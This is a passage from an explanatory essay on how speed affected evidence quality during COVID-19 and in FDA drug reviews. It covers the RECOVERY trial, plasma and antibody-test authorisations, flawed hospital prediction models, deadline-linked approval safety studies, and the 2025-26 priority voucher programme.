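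The count does not support that. Knowlson and colleagues sorted trials by publication date, and a trial published after August 2020 may have begun long before. RECOVERY was already comparing plasma with usual care in June. *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* (Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues, 2022) identified ten plasma trials that appeared to duplicate earlier ones, and all ten had started by the end of June. The count also covers six months before the EUA but 13 months after it. The pattern also depends on a few treatments. Plasma, remdesivir and hydroxychloroquine account for 30 of the 34 trials published after an EUA, while the antibody drug sotrovimab had none.

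Knowlson and colleagues do not prove their point either, since a count of publications does not measure how many patients declined to join a trial. Their concern also applies better to the expanded access programme, which was treating patients without a control group five months before the EUA. RECOVERY's planners calculated that 2,000 treated patients and 4,000 controls would be enough to detect a one-fifth reduction in deaths. Those 6,000 patients equal about 6% of the number who received plasma through the American programme. The United States had enough patients for such a trial, although organising one is harder than shipping plasma.

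The stronger argument in the reply is about timing. Antibodies should work best before the patient's own immune system has responded, but RECOVERY enrolled people who had been ill for up to two weeks. Paneth and colleagues cite two randomised trials in which early plasma reduced breathing problems or hospital admissions among people outside hospital, and a pooled analysis that found 37% fewer deaths with early use in hospital. They may well be right that early plasma helps some patients, especially those with weak immune systems. They add that 494 people in RECOVERY's plasma group never received plasma, but these were fewer than one in ten of the group, too few to hide a large benefit.

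However, the EUA was for hospital patients, and according to Paneth and colleagues about 40% of American inpatients were receiving plasma by the autumn of 2020. They complain that trials like RECOVERY "tested the wrong use case". If they are right, the EUA also authorised the wrong use. The two outpatient trials support treating people the EUA did not cover.

Deaths rose as American hospitals used less plasma, down to about 10% of inpatients by March 2021. Too much else changed over that winter for this to show that plasma was saving people. The claim that many Americans owe their lives to the emergency use authorisation could be true, but showing it would require a comparison with similar untreated patients.

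Baricitinib, an anti-inflammatory drug, is a stronger case for early authorisation. The FDA authorised it for emergency use on the basis of one well-run randomised controlled trial in which treated patients recovered sooner. A second trial missed its main goal of slowing the disease, but there were 43% fewer deaths at 28 days among treated patients. American doctors could use baricitinib for 16 months before the World Health Organization recommended it for severe cases in March 2022.

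### How RECOVERY got an answer in 98 days

Investigators at the University of Oxford completed a draft protocol for the RECOVERY trial on 10 March 2020, submitted it for ethical and regulatory approval on 13 March, and enrolled the first patient on 19 March. On 16 June, 98 days after completing the draft, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. By then they had randomised more than 11,000 patients among several treatments, including 6,425 in the dexamethasone comparison, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*.

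Overall, dexamethasone lowered the share of patients who died within 28 days from 25.7% to 22.9%. Deaths fell by about a third among patients on ventilators and a fifth among those receiving only oxygen. Patients who needed neither did not benefit. British health officials recommended the drug within four hours of the announcement.

Doctors would also have done badly by following the best guess of the time. In March 2020 most treatment guidelines advised against steroids, and many recommended hydroxychloroquine or the HIV drug combination lopinavir-ritonavir. The trial showed that the steroid dexamethasone worked and the other two treatments did not. The University of Oxford's *RECOVERY Trial*, an account written to demonstrate the impact of the university's research, cites an estimate that dexamethasone saved 12,000 lives in Britain in the second half of 2020. The worldwide estimate of 650,000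 assumes that the drug works equally well where oxygen is scarce. Both estimates have wide margins, but even the low end for Britain is over 4,000.

Much of RECOVERY's speed came from limiting the work required of hospital staff. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025) compares RECOVERY with a conventional trial. In RECOVERY, staff trained themselves in 20 minutes. Patients received a three-page leaflet, and an independent doctor could act as legal representative for someone too ill to consent. Staff filled in a one-page form at the start and another when the patient left hospital, died or reached 28 days. Researchers obtained most other information from records the health service already kept, and could follow patients who moved to another hospital.

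The treatments also shared a control group. The first four drugs were hydroxychloroquine, dexamethasone, lopinavir-ritonavir and the antibiotic azithromycin, and twice as many patients received usual care alone as were assigned to each drug. If each drug needed 2,000 patients and 4,000 controls, four separate trials would need 24,000 people, but one trial with shared controls would need 12,000. In practice the saving was a little smaller, because some patients could not safely take every drug and the control groups did not overlap completely.

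The investigators did without a placebo and without line-by-line checks of the forms against hospital records, and doctors and patients knew who was getting which drug. This would be a serious weakness in a study of pain or tiredness, where hope can influence what patients report, but it matters much less when the outcome is death.

The RECOVERY trial's organisers kept random assignment, written consent and a control group, and they counted deaths rather than a surrogate such as the amount of virus. They also kept an independent committee, which at first reviewed the results every two weeks. Frequent checks make it more likely that chance alone will produce an impressive result, so the committee required very strong evidence to stop early. Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues (2022) report in *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* that the British regulator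 several times asked the committee to suspend recruitment or hand over interim figures on deaths. The committee did not release those figures, because a result based on too little data could have ended a comparison too soon.

Not everyone could run a trial as quickly as Britain's RECOVERY. Britain had a national health service with linked records, and Oxford researchers had spent decades simplifying large trials. The chief medical officer urged every hospital to take part, and 176 hospital organisations did. The trial still recruited only about 10% of British patients admitted with COVID-19 in 2020, so a trial can be fast without enrolling most patients.

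### Hundreds of trials that were too small

Most researchers planned far smaller trials than RECOVERY. The median randomised trial in the survey by McLean and colleagues had a target of 140 patients. If a trial of that size had tested dexamethasone and the death rates had matched RECOVERY's, about 18 people would have died with usual care and 16 with the drug, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Six other randomised trials found no difference in deaths with steroids, according to *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients*.

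*Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* gives the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that prevents a quarter of deaths:

| Share who die without the treatment | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,005 |
| 20% | 906 |
| 30% | 540 |
| 40% | 356 |
| 50% | 247 |

Even in the last row, where half of the untreated patients die, a trial needs 494 people. Dexamethasone prevented only about a ninth of deaths overall, so detecting its effect required thousands of patients.

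Small trials are sometimes reasonable, as in phase 2, and researchers can pool their results if the trials measure the same things. But only 26% of the studies that McLean and colleagues found said they would share data on individual patients. Many trials were also slow. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* covered 689 trials, of which 35 had finished by early July 2020, with 3,071 patients in total. RECOVERY had enrolled more than three times as many patients by mid-May.

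Hutchinson and colleagues tried to measure how many trials were worth running. They checked whether each of 500 trials that began in the first half of 2020 avoided repeating an earlier trial, was well designed and could recruit enough patients. Of the 194 they could judge on all three criteria, 29.9% met them all. More than a fifth of the 500 had serious trouble recruiting.

The 29.9% figure probably makes the trials look worse than they were, because a trial counted as well designed only if neither patients nor doctors knew who received the treatment. About half of the later-phase trials did not meet this requirement, and RECOVERY would not have met it either. The researchers were more lenient about duplication. They classed only 4.1% of trials as redundant, but a trial could avoid being counted by measuring its main outcome slightly differently. When they ignored such differences and the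 choice of control group, 82% of trials resembled an earlier one.

Hutchinson and colleagues point out that weak study designs and poor coordination were common before the pandemic, so urgency was not their only cause. The emergency made these problems more harmful, because patients and researchers were needed elsewhere.

### Does an emergency excuse weaker research?

In spring 2020, before the RECOVERY trial had reported results, London and Kimmelman argued against "research exceptionalism", the belief that urgency justifies lower standards for research. *Panics, Crises and Health Research Ethics* (2020) reproduces much of their argument against three assumptions behind that belief.

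London and Kimmelman argue that the reasons for careful methods still apply when research is urgent, and they reject the assumption that flawed evidence now is better than good evidence later. Hydroxychloroquine closely fits the pattern they describe. Early studies often suggest benefits that later trials fail to confirm. In the meantime, false leads use up scarce resources, and doctors and patients who have come to believe in a drug become reluctant to join a randomised trial of it.

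Another objection is that random assignment conflicts with a doctor's duty of care. They answer with clinical equipoise, which means uncertainty about whether a treatment is better than the alternatives. While that uncertainty lasts, nobody in the trial receives care known to be worse.

The last assumption is that researchers may organise their work as they please. London and Kimmelman think that a pandemic makes this freedom harder to defend, because doctors and governments depend on the results. They propose five conditions for a trial:

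- **Importance:** it should address a real gap in the evidence.
- **Rigorous design:** its methods should be able to give a clear answer.
- **Analytical integrity:** researchers should register their plan in advance and analyse the data accordingly.
- **Complete reporting:** they should publish all the results promptly.
- **Feasibility:** they should have a credible chance of finishing while the answer is still useful.

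Urgency is a legitimate concern in planning a trial, because an epidemic may end before enough patients have enrolled. An early remdesivir trial in Wuhan stopped after 237 of its planned 453 patients because the outbreak there had subsided, and the result was inconclusive. This risk is a reason to recruit faster and across more hospitals, but not to leave out the control group. London and Kimmelman recommend shared trials and ask regulators to withhold emergency use authorisations until researchers have established a treatment's merits.

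### The doctor with a dying patient

The most serious objection to randomising patients is that a doctor owes a dying patient the best available care, and the patient has not agreed to go without a drug for the sake of strangers. If the doctor believes a drug is more likely to help than to harm, assigning treatment at random can feel like a betrayal. The clinician Derek Angus, quoted in *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19*, called randomisation "profoundly uncomfortable" for this reason. Angus added that doctors see the benefits of learning as abstract, remote and beyond their responsibility.

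An individual doctor may feel sure while the profession is divided, so equipoise does not fully answer this objection. But such confidence proved unreliable in 2020, which weakens the objection. Doctors who followed the prevailing guidelines in March would often have given hydroxychloroquine and withheld dexamethasone, and both choices would have been wrong. When a doctor's belief is no better founded than that, a patient loses little by entering a trial, as in the earlier example in which doctors treated a random half of the early patients.

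RECOVERY also let doctors rule out any drug they thought unsuitable for a particular patient, so that the patient could not be randomly assigned to it. Only 83% of the patients in the trial were eligible for dexamethasone.

The objection is hardest to answer when the patient's hospital is not taking part in any trial, because refusing the drug then produces no evidence. The hydroxychloroquine EUA allowed for this by covering only patients who could not join a trial. It was the only one of the eight treatment EUAs with that condition. Knowlson and colleagues would have put the condition on all eight, or preferably issued no EUAs, so that hospitals had to join trials to get the drugs. Requiring this is fair to patients only if there is a trial simple enough for an overwhelmed hospital to run.

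## What happened when COVID-19 tests and hospital software went into use unchecked?

A bad drug harms the people who take it, but a faulty blood test, X-ray-reading program or AI model evaluation can mislead everyone who acts on its results. In 2020, for example, doctors looked for plasma donors partly by testing people for antibodies, so a faulty antibody test could spoil a treatment as well as a diagnosis.

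### Why the FDA let antibody tests through

The FDA had just seen the harm a slow start to testing could do. On 4 February 2020 it authorised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC) diagnostic test, which looks for the virus itself. Within days, laboratories reported that parts of the kit did not work. An FDA official who visited the CDC concluded that the design was sound and that the kits had been contaminated during manufacture. On 21 February only seven public health laboratories were using the test, and the country had no other authorised test until 29 February, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a report by the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General.

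The FDA responded by letting qualified laboratories use their own diagnostic tests first and apply for an EUA within 15 business days. On 16 March it let developers sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection in the blood, without ever applying for an EUA. Developers had to validate the test themselves, notify the FDA, and warn users that the agency had not reviewed it and that the result could not diagnose or rule out an infection. The FDA restricted the tests to laboratories certified for complex work.

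Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the FDA officials in charge of medical devices and diagnostic tests, explained the decision in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2021. Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021) reprints long extracts from their article. Reports of infections without symptoms had convinced the agency that scientists needed antibody tests to learn how far the virus had spread. Doctors rarely used such tests to treat patients, so the risk looked small. The FDA also had too few reviewers and wanted them to work on diagnostic tests.

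But people soon wanted to use antibody tests to prove they were immune. On 31 March, 113 members of Congress urged the government to deploy the tests quickly so that Americans who were immune could leave home. Several governments considered "immunity passports", although nobody knew how much protection antibodies gave or for how long (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021, *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19*). Shuren and Stenzel, quoted by MedTech Dive, complain that insurers paid for uses that had no scientific support.

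### What the checks found

By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on sale. Some sellers had previously marketed scar lotion or "male enhancement powder", and some falsely claimed FDA approval. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests advertised as correctly clearing 97% of uninfected people, a measure called specificity. West and colleagues report that the true figure was close to 20%, so about four in five uninfected people would have tested positive. Other countries also received faulty tests. Spain returned a defective batch, and the replacement was defective too.

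The US government then began testing the kits itself, the first time it had done so to inform FDA authorisations. The National Cancer Institute (NCI) assembled a panel of 110 frozen blood samples, 30 with antibodies and 80 without. By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the EUA requests for tests the NCI had checked lacked adequate performance data.

The FDA reversed its policy on 4 May, after seven weeks. Commercial manufacturers now had to apply for an EUA within 10 business days. The agency also required at least 95% specificity and 90% sensitivity (the share of previously infected people whom a test detects). By February 2021 it had removed 225 tests from its list, sent 15 warning letters and put 88 firms on import alert. Some of the 225 may have been accurate, because manufacturers that chose not to apply also had to stop selling. Nobody recalled the bad tests that customers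 had already bought.

Shuren and Stenzel called the March policy "flawed" and wrote that, knowing what they knew by 2021, they would not have allowed sales without review. They partly blamed officials who had promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy, but accepted that the policy had let so many tests onto the market.

The FDA's original decision had some merit. On the day of the reversal, Shah and Shuren argued in *Insight into FDA’s Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that early access had already produced useful information, and that several laboratories had run their own checks and used only the tests that passed. *Performance characteristics of five immunoassays for SARS-CoV-2*, a comparison on more than 1,500 blood samples, put the specificity of Abbott's test at 99.9%. But scientists need one accurate test to survey a population, and 164 tests of unknown accuracy can't replace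 it. The FDA had a good reason to hurry a few tests into laboratories, but not to open the whole market.

### Why a test that is 95% specific misleads

Suppose 2% of a town's 10,000 people have had COVID-19, and everyone takes a test that just meets the FDA's May standard. Of the 200 who have had it, 180 test positive. Of the 9,800 who have not, 490 (5%) also test positive. Only 180 of the 670 positive results are right, so nearly three in four people who test positive have never had COVID-19.

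| Test used | Correct positives | False positives | Share of positives that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitive, 95% specific | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Two such tests, both positive | 162 | about 25 | 87% |
| Abbott (92.7% sensitive, 99.9% specific) | 185 | about 10 | 95% |

The second row assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently. Shah and Shuren warned that positive results are less reliable when past infection is rare, and suggested that some people might need two tests. Positive results from the same test are much more reliable where the disease has spread widely. If 20% of the town had been infected, 82% of the positive results would be correct.

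Scientists running a survey can correct for false positives by subtracting the false positive rate from the share who tested positive, then dividing by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Here that gives (6.7% − 5%) / 0.85, or 2%, the correct share. But the correction only works if they know the specificity. If it were actually 93.3%, the same 6.7% of people would test positive in a town where nobody had caught the virus. A mediocre test can therefore be good enough for a survey if its error rates are known. An unvalidated test is close to useless for surveys, which were the FDA's main reason for releasing the tests early.

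### How long the missing check would have taken

The laboratory work was quick once the samples were ready. The Frederick National Laboratory, which did the NCI's testing, ran a kit from the Chinese company Wondfo on a single day in June 2021, according to an evaluation report published by the FDA. Laredo's test had a specificity of 20%, so it would have produced about 64 false positives from the panel's 80 negative samples, and a day would have been enough to reject it.

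Assembling the panel took longer. The government began the work in March 2020, and by 4 May the NCI had sent the FDA results for 13 kits. Blood from recovered patients was scarce that spring. Of the test developers who answered the HHS Office of Inspector General's question about validation samples, 77% had found the samples at least somewhat hard to get. But a check for false positives needs only blood from people who never had the disease, so any sample stored before the pandemic would do. The comparison that included Abbott's test used 976 such samples, collected between 2014 and 2016.

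A quick panel is enough to reject a terrible test, but not to show that a test is good enough for a town where few people have been infected. By the rule of three, a kit with no false positives among 80 negative samples could still have a false positive rate of almost 4%. A laboratory would need about 600 negative samples, again with no false positives, to rule out a rate above 0.5%.

Requiring an EUA from the start would have delayed the first antibody test by only about two weeks, since the FDA authorised one on 1 April. Other tests would have waited longer, because the agency had authorised only 12 by 4 May and its staff were already overwhelmed. The FDA can also miss a poor test when it reviews an application. It granted Chembio's antibody test an EUA, then withdrew the authorisation in June after the NCI found that the test performed poorly.

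The FDA's early release of diagnostic tests is easier to defend, although it also let faulty products through. The agency found design or validation problems in 82 of the 125 EUA requests it analysed from laboratories that had developed their own diagnostic tests. Nobody knows how many patients got wrong results. But a sick patient needed an answer within days, and the alternative was often no test. The CDC's kit, moreover, had failed despite having an EUA. Reviewers can't detect factory contamination by reading an application. A trial run at several laboratories before the kits shipped would probably have revealed it within days, since that is how long the laboratories took to notice.

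### Software that predicted who was ill

Researchers also rushed to build software for hospitals. Some models estimated whether a patient had COVID-19, and others, called prognostic models, estimated whether a patient would get worse or die. Many used machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in the records or scans of past patients. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) kept a running review of these models in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*. By 7 April 2020 they had found 66 models and advised doctors not to use any of them.

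In the final version, which covers studies up to February 2021, Wynants and colleagues counted 731 new models or tests of existing ones. They rated the 606 that concerned prognosis:

| Risk of bias | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High | 545 | 90% |
| Unclear | 32 | 5% |
| Low | 29 | 5% |

A high risk of bias means that a study's methods probably made the model look better than it was. It doesn't prove that the model was useless or harmed anyone.

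The usual measure of such models is the C index, which is the chance that a model gave a higher risk to a patient who got worse than to one who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Across all the studies of COVID-19 patients, half of the reported scores were above 0.81, and some reached 1. In the low-bias tests on new patients, scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.78.

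The most common fault was too little data. The median model was built on data from 414 patients, only 74 of whom had the outcome it was meant to predict. With so few cases, a model can easily fit coincidences that do not recur in other patients. Researchers had tested 96 of the models only on the data used to build them. Some researchers also left out patients who were still in hospital when the study ended, which distorts the results if those patients had the longest illnesses. Urgency explains part of this, but for 151 models only the statistical analysis was in doubt, and improving it would not have required more patients.

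### Models that could tell children from adults

Models that read chest X-rays and CT scans had a further weakness, because they could rely on clues in the image that have nothing to do with disease. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) found 2,212 studies in their search for work on such models. They examined 61 in detail and judged that none of the models was fit for clinical use. Their standard was strict, and they had excluded another 258 relevant studies, including some from leading journals, for poor documentation. A poorly documented model may still work.

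Even so, the faults in the remaining 61 were basic. Sixteen used a collection of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as the comparison group, while their COVID-19 patients were adults. A model could score well on those images by telling adults from children. Other models may have learned to recognize where an image came from. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment in which a computer could identify the source collection almost perfectly even after researchers removed the lungs from the X-rays.

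Testing a model on images from a different source would expose many such shortcuts, but 47 of the 61 studies tested only on images from the same source as the training data. One team believed it had used an outside collection, but that collection contained its training images. This mistake was easy to make because people had merged public collections and republished them under new names.

Most of these faults had a quick check. The times below are rough estimates for a team that already has its data.

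| Fault | Check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Children as the comparison group | Compare the ages of the two groups | Minutes |
| Model recognises the source of an image | Cover the lungs and run the model again | Hours |
| Same images in training and testing | Search for duplicates | Hours |
| Too few patients | Calculate the number needed before starting | Minutes, but finding more patients may take months |
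| No outside test | Run the model on another hospital's records | Days, plus weeks or months to get access |

### How the models did on new patients

Of the 381 new prognostic models, 161 came in a form doctors could use, such as a web calculator or scoring sheet. Wynants and colleagues also learned of models in clinical use that had never been described in a scientific publication, so outsiders could not check their methods.

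Outside tests did not require a huge effort, since one study of the records of 411 patients at a single British centre produced all 22 that Wynants and colleagues rated at low risk of bias. The two best predictors of deterioration were NEWS2, a general early warning score based on simple measurements such as breathing rate and blood pressure, and a new model that added blood tests and age to NEWS2. At that centre, at least, doctors would have lost little by using NEWS2 instead of most of the new models.

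The four QCovid models, which estimate the British public's risk of hospital admission and death from COVID-19, were exceptions and rated well for both method and accuracy. An outside test revealed that they underestimated the danger to the people at highest risk, and researchers then corrected this.

A model that passes testing in one place may still fail elsewhere. *Regional performance variation in external validation of four prediction models for severity* reports that the four models performed differently across regions. Vaccines, new variants and better treatment also change how likely a patient is to die, so a model that was accurate in 2020 can give the wrong risk a year later. Hospitals therefore need to keep comparing a model's predictions with what happens to their own patients, even if its developers tested it carefully before release.

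## Do regulators make more mistakes against a deadline?

A company has usually finished its trials by the time it applies to sell a new drug, so a regulator in a hurry can shorten only the time it spends reading about them. An application can run to 100,000 pages. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) explains that reviewers decide not only whether to approve a drug but also what it is for, at what dose and with what warnings. A rushed review could therefore let a useful drug onto the market at an unsafe dose, or without a warning about a dangerous interaction.

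### Deadlines tied to industry fees

Until 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Critics complained more about how slowly it approved drugs than about the ones it rejected. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies began to pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA promised to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for "priority" drugs, which treat a disease that has no satisfactory treatment or improve significantly on existing treatments. For other drugs it was 12 months, cut to 10 in 1997.

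Missing too many deadlines could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees. The fees now cover more than half of the drug review budget, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process*. Once a review has missed its deadline, it can no longer help the agency reach its target of finishing 90% on time, so staff have less reason to hurry.

The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If a drug prevents 1,000 deaths a year, having it 14 months earlier saves nearly 1,200 lives. The extra staff probably saved some of that time, because they could start on applications sooner without reading them less carefully.

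### The Harvard study and the FDA's objection

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, published a study of these deadlines with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. Of the near-deadline drugs, 14% later left the market or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, compared with 3% of the others.

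The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of its drug centre, added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In Carpenter's data only 88 of 314 drugs were approved in that window, so the two sides must have counted differently.

That July the journal printed letters from both sides. Carpenter admitted that the study had missed "four or five of the black box warnings", but said the FDA's own records had missed many too, and put the raw data online. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures:

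| | Near-deadline drugs | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected, July 2008 | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 |

The near-deadline drugs were still three times as likely to have a severe problem, down from nearly five times. About 13 near-deadline drugs had a severe problem, compared with about 11 in the other group. A gap that large would seldom arise by chance, but it depends on so few drugs that a disagreement over how to classify them can decide the result. If five of the 13 had the wrong dates and belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 10% and 7%.

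### A follow-up with more drugs

Carpenter returned to the question in 2012 with different co-authors, including Chattopadhyay. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* first checked whether deadlines change when the FDA decides, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. It stayed high in the seventh month, then dropped steeply. Before 1992 there was no such peak. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month while the deadline was 12 months and moved to the tenth month when the deadline did, a shift that is hard to explain except by the deadline.

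They then looked at what happened to 337 drugs approved from 1993 onwards. They reported odds ratios, which for rare events are roughly how many times as likely the event is. The ranges below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Later event | Odds ratio for near-deadline drugs | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
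| Company stops selling a dosage form | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The last result could easily be due to chance. The first two probably are not, but the ranges are so wide that the true effect on withdrawals could be modest or very large. Near-deadline drugs also led to more safety alerts. The direction of the finding held after the correction and in the larger sample. Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2017 paper that challenges how robust the original result was. Two of its authors had signed the FDA's letter in 2008.

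Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the mistakes happen at the end of a review, when staff agree on the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that deadlines made them rush this work and left too little time to consult outside advisers. The FDA did hold fewer advisory meetings about new drugs once it had deadlines. If Carpenter and colleagues are right, some of the later black-box warnings could have been on the label from the start, perhaps with only a few more weeks of review and no new trial.

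### Were the drugs simply harder to judge?

Reviewers may approve the easy drugs early and take until the deadline on the ones that worry them. In that case, near-deadline drugs would cause more harm even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to adjust for this by controlling for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. They also matched near-deadline drugs with similar ones approved at other times. They concede that no method of this kind can remove every hidden difference.

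The timing of approvals is another reason to doubt that difficulty explains everything. The FDA approved few drugs well before the deadline, so most of the comparison drugs had probably spent longer under review than the near-deadline drugs. If worrying drugs take longest to review, the comparison group should have contained more of them, yet it had fewer safety problems. The later approvals may have been safer because the FDA sometimes sends an application back to the company for more work, which gives reviewers more information as well as more time.

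### The rush before the holidays

Cohen and colleagues looked for surges in drug approvals that no legal deadline had caused. December accounted for 18.6% of the approvals they collected from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea since 1980, more than double the average for other months. American approvals were also 45.5% more common in the last ten days of a month than in earlier ten-day periods. The FDA's financial year ends in September, so a budget deadline can't explain the December surge.

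Approvals rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the United States or Europe. The most likely explanation is that regulators finish pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported side effects than those approved in other months, in both the United States and the European Union. The American estimate was only borderline significant when Cohen and colleagues compared drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. Drugs approved at the end of a month showed a similar increase. The pattern remained when they accounted for how widely Americans used each drug, which matters because drugs taken by more people attract more reports.

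The Thanksgiving result is the hardest to attribute to differences between the drugs. Drugs that the FDA approved in the week before the holiday had more reported side effects, while drugs that European regulators approved in the same week did not. There is no obvious reason why riskier drugs would come up for decision that week in the United States but not in Europe.

Another of their checks fits the theory less well. Cohen and colleagues used application dates to work out which American drugs were due for a decision in December. These drugs had no more reported side effects than others, which suggests that companies were not timing weak applications to arrive in a busy month. But the FDA must have approved some of these drugs in December, so if the rush made reviews worse, the group as a whole should show slightly more harm. The effect may have been too diluted to detect. Or reviewers may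 choose which drugs to finish before the holidays, and the ones they choose may be riskier.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that these rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. For the lower figure, they start with 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 side-effect reports per drug. One-fifth more reports per drug makes roughly 18,500 extra reports, of which 7.6% involve a death. This calculation treats every reported death as one that the drug caused, although a report only records a suspicion. The estimate also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

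The researchers acknowledge that a laxer review could do good if regulators are normally too cautious, as Lo and Montazerhodjat argue they are about the deadliest cancers. But in that case the FDA should relax its standard for those diseases all year. The end of the year is no reason to give a drug for a mild illness an easier review. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators re-examine in January any drugs they approved in a rush.

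A tired or hurried reviewer might approve a drug rather than reject it because companies and patients complain about a rejection at once, and politicians and journalists count approvals as output. The harm from a bad approval may take years to appear, and nobody sees the harm that a good rejection prevented.

### A promise of one to two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a program under which it aimed to decide on selected drugs within one or two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. Companies could submit material for an early look before their trials had finished, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces voucher program to speed drug reviews*. Marty Makary, the commissioner, defended the idea by saying "We've got to try new things", as quoted in Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026).

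The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five priorities: public health crises, innovative treatments, large unmet medical needs, manufacturing in the United States, and affordability. The FDA says the standards for safety and effectiveness are unchanged and that reviewers reach their own recommendations before discussing them with a panel of senior officials.

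The first three priorities can support an urgency argument, because patients may suffer while they wait. The other two, lower prices and American factories, may be good for the country, but neither is a reason to spend less time checking whether a drug is safe. Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* that the White House repeatedly announced price cuts by companies that also received vouchers. Makary valued a voucher at more than $100 million.

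The FDA first described a pilot of no more than five drugs, but it awarded the first nine vouchers in October 2025 and had awarded 18 by January. Staff recommended some early candidates because they could review them quickly. The first approval, in December, was for a generic antibiotic. A good safety record for drugs like these would not show that reviewers can judge an unfamiliar drug in the same time.

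The FDA shortened an initial check when it reviewed Eli Lilly's anti-obesity pill. For more than 30 years, the agency had set aside 60 days at the start of each review to check that the application wasn't missing essential information. Lilly's executives expected approval within two months, which left no time for this check, and then asked the FDA to complete it in one week. The two sides agreed on two weeks. One person involved told Perrone that important data on the drug's chemistry still seemed to be missing. The same person said that when reviewers objected, a senior official told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound.

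That answer is weak because the missing papers were more than a formality. Reviewers need data on a drug's chemistry to know whether the science is sound. The check also saves time when it works, because a gap that staff find in the first weeks doesn't hold up the review later. The FDA eventually approved the pill, but the approval doesn't show whether the gap mattered.

### The reviews that ran late

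In January 2026 Reuters reported, based on internal documents, that the FDA had delayed decisions on two voucher drugs. One was Sanofi's Tzield, which was already on sale and which the company wanted to offer to people with late-stage type 1 diabetes. Reviewers had planned to decide by 21 November 2025, but they delayed the decision for more than a month because of a death that the agency considered related to treatment. They also asked Sanofi about a seizure and a blood clot in other patients.

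The other was bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for a rare disorder that makes sunlight extremely painful. Disc wanted approval on early evidence, and reviewers doubted that the trial results for pain-free time in the sun, a secondary measure, were statistically strong enough to show a benefit. They were also checking whether people might abuse the drug, and delayed the decision by two weeks. Disc's chief executive said the data showed a solid safety record and several medical benefits.

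Decisions on the Lilly pill and a lung cancer drug were also delayed. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a professor of health policy, called the agency's willingness to pause "a very good sign". The delays suggest that the one-to-two-month target was less strict than the deadlines of 1992, since reviewers could miss it without endangering the agency's fees. They also show the risk the target created, since the worrying reports about Tzield had to reach someone with enough time and authority to pause the review.

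One of the critics' main concerns was who had the authority to decide. The FDA said the relevant part of the agency still made the decision, but people familiar with the process told Perrone that senior leaders voted rather than staff reviewers. Two top officials, George Tidmarsh and Sara Brenner, declined to sign approvals because they doubted whether the programme was legal. Dan Troy, once the agency's chief lawyer, thought the law gave the commissioner enough discretion.

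Other critics objected to the timetable itself. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, said that a review in one or two months had no scientific precedent. Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs until 2025, called the target almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (Eglovitch 2026, *DIA*). Richard Pazdur, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, said in Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* that the aim should be efficiency, not a set number of months.

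Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA planned to pay quarterly bonuses of several thousand dollars to reviewers who did high-quality work ahead of schedule. A manager can see within the quarter that a review finished early, but may need years to learn whether the reviewer missed something.

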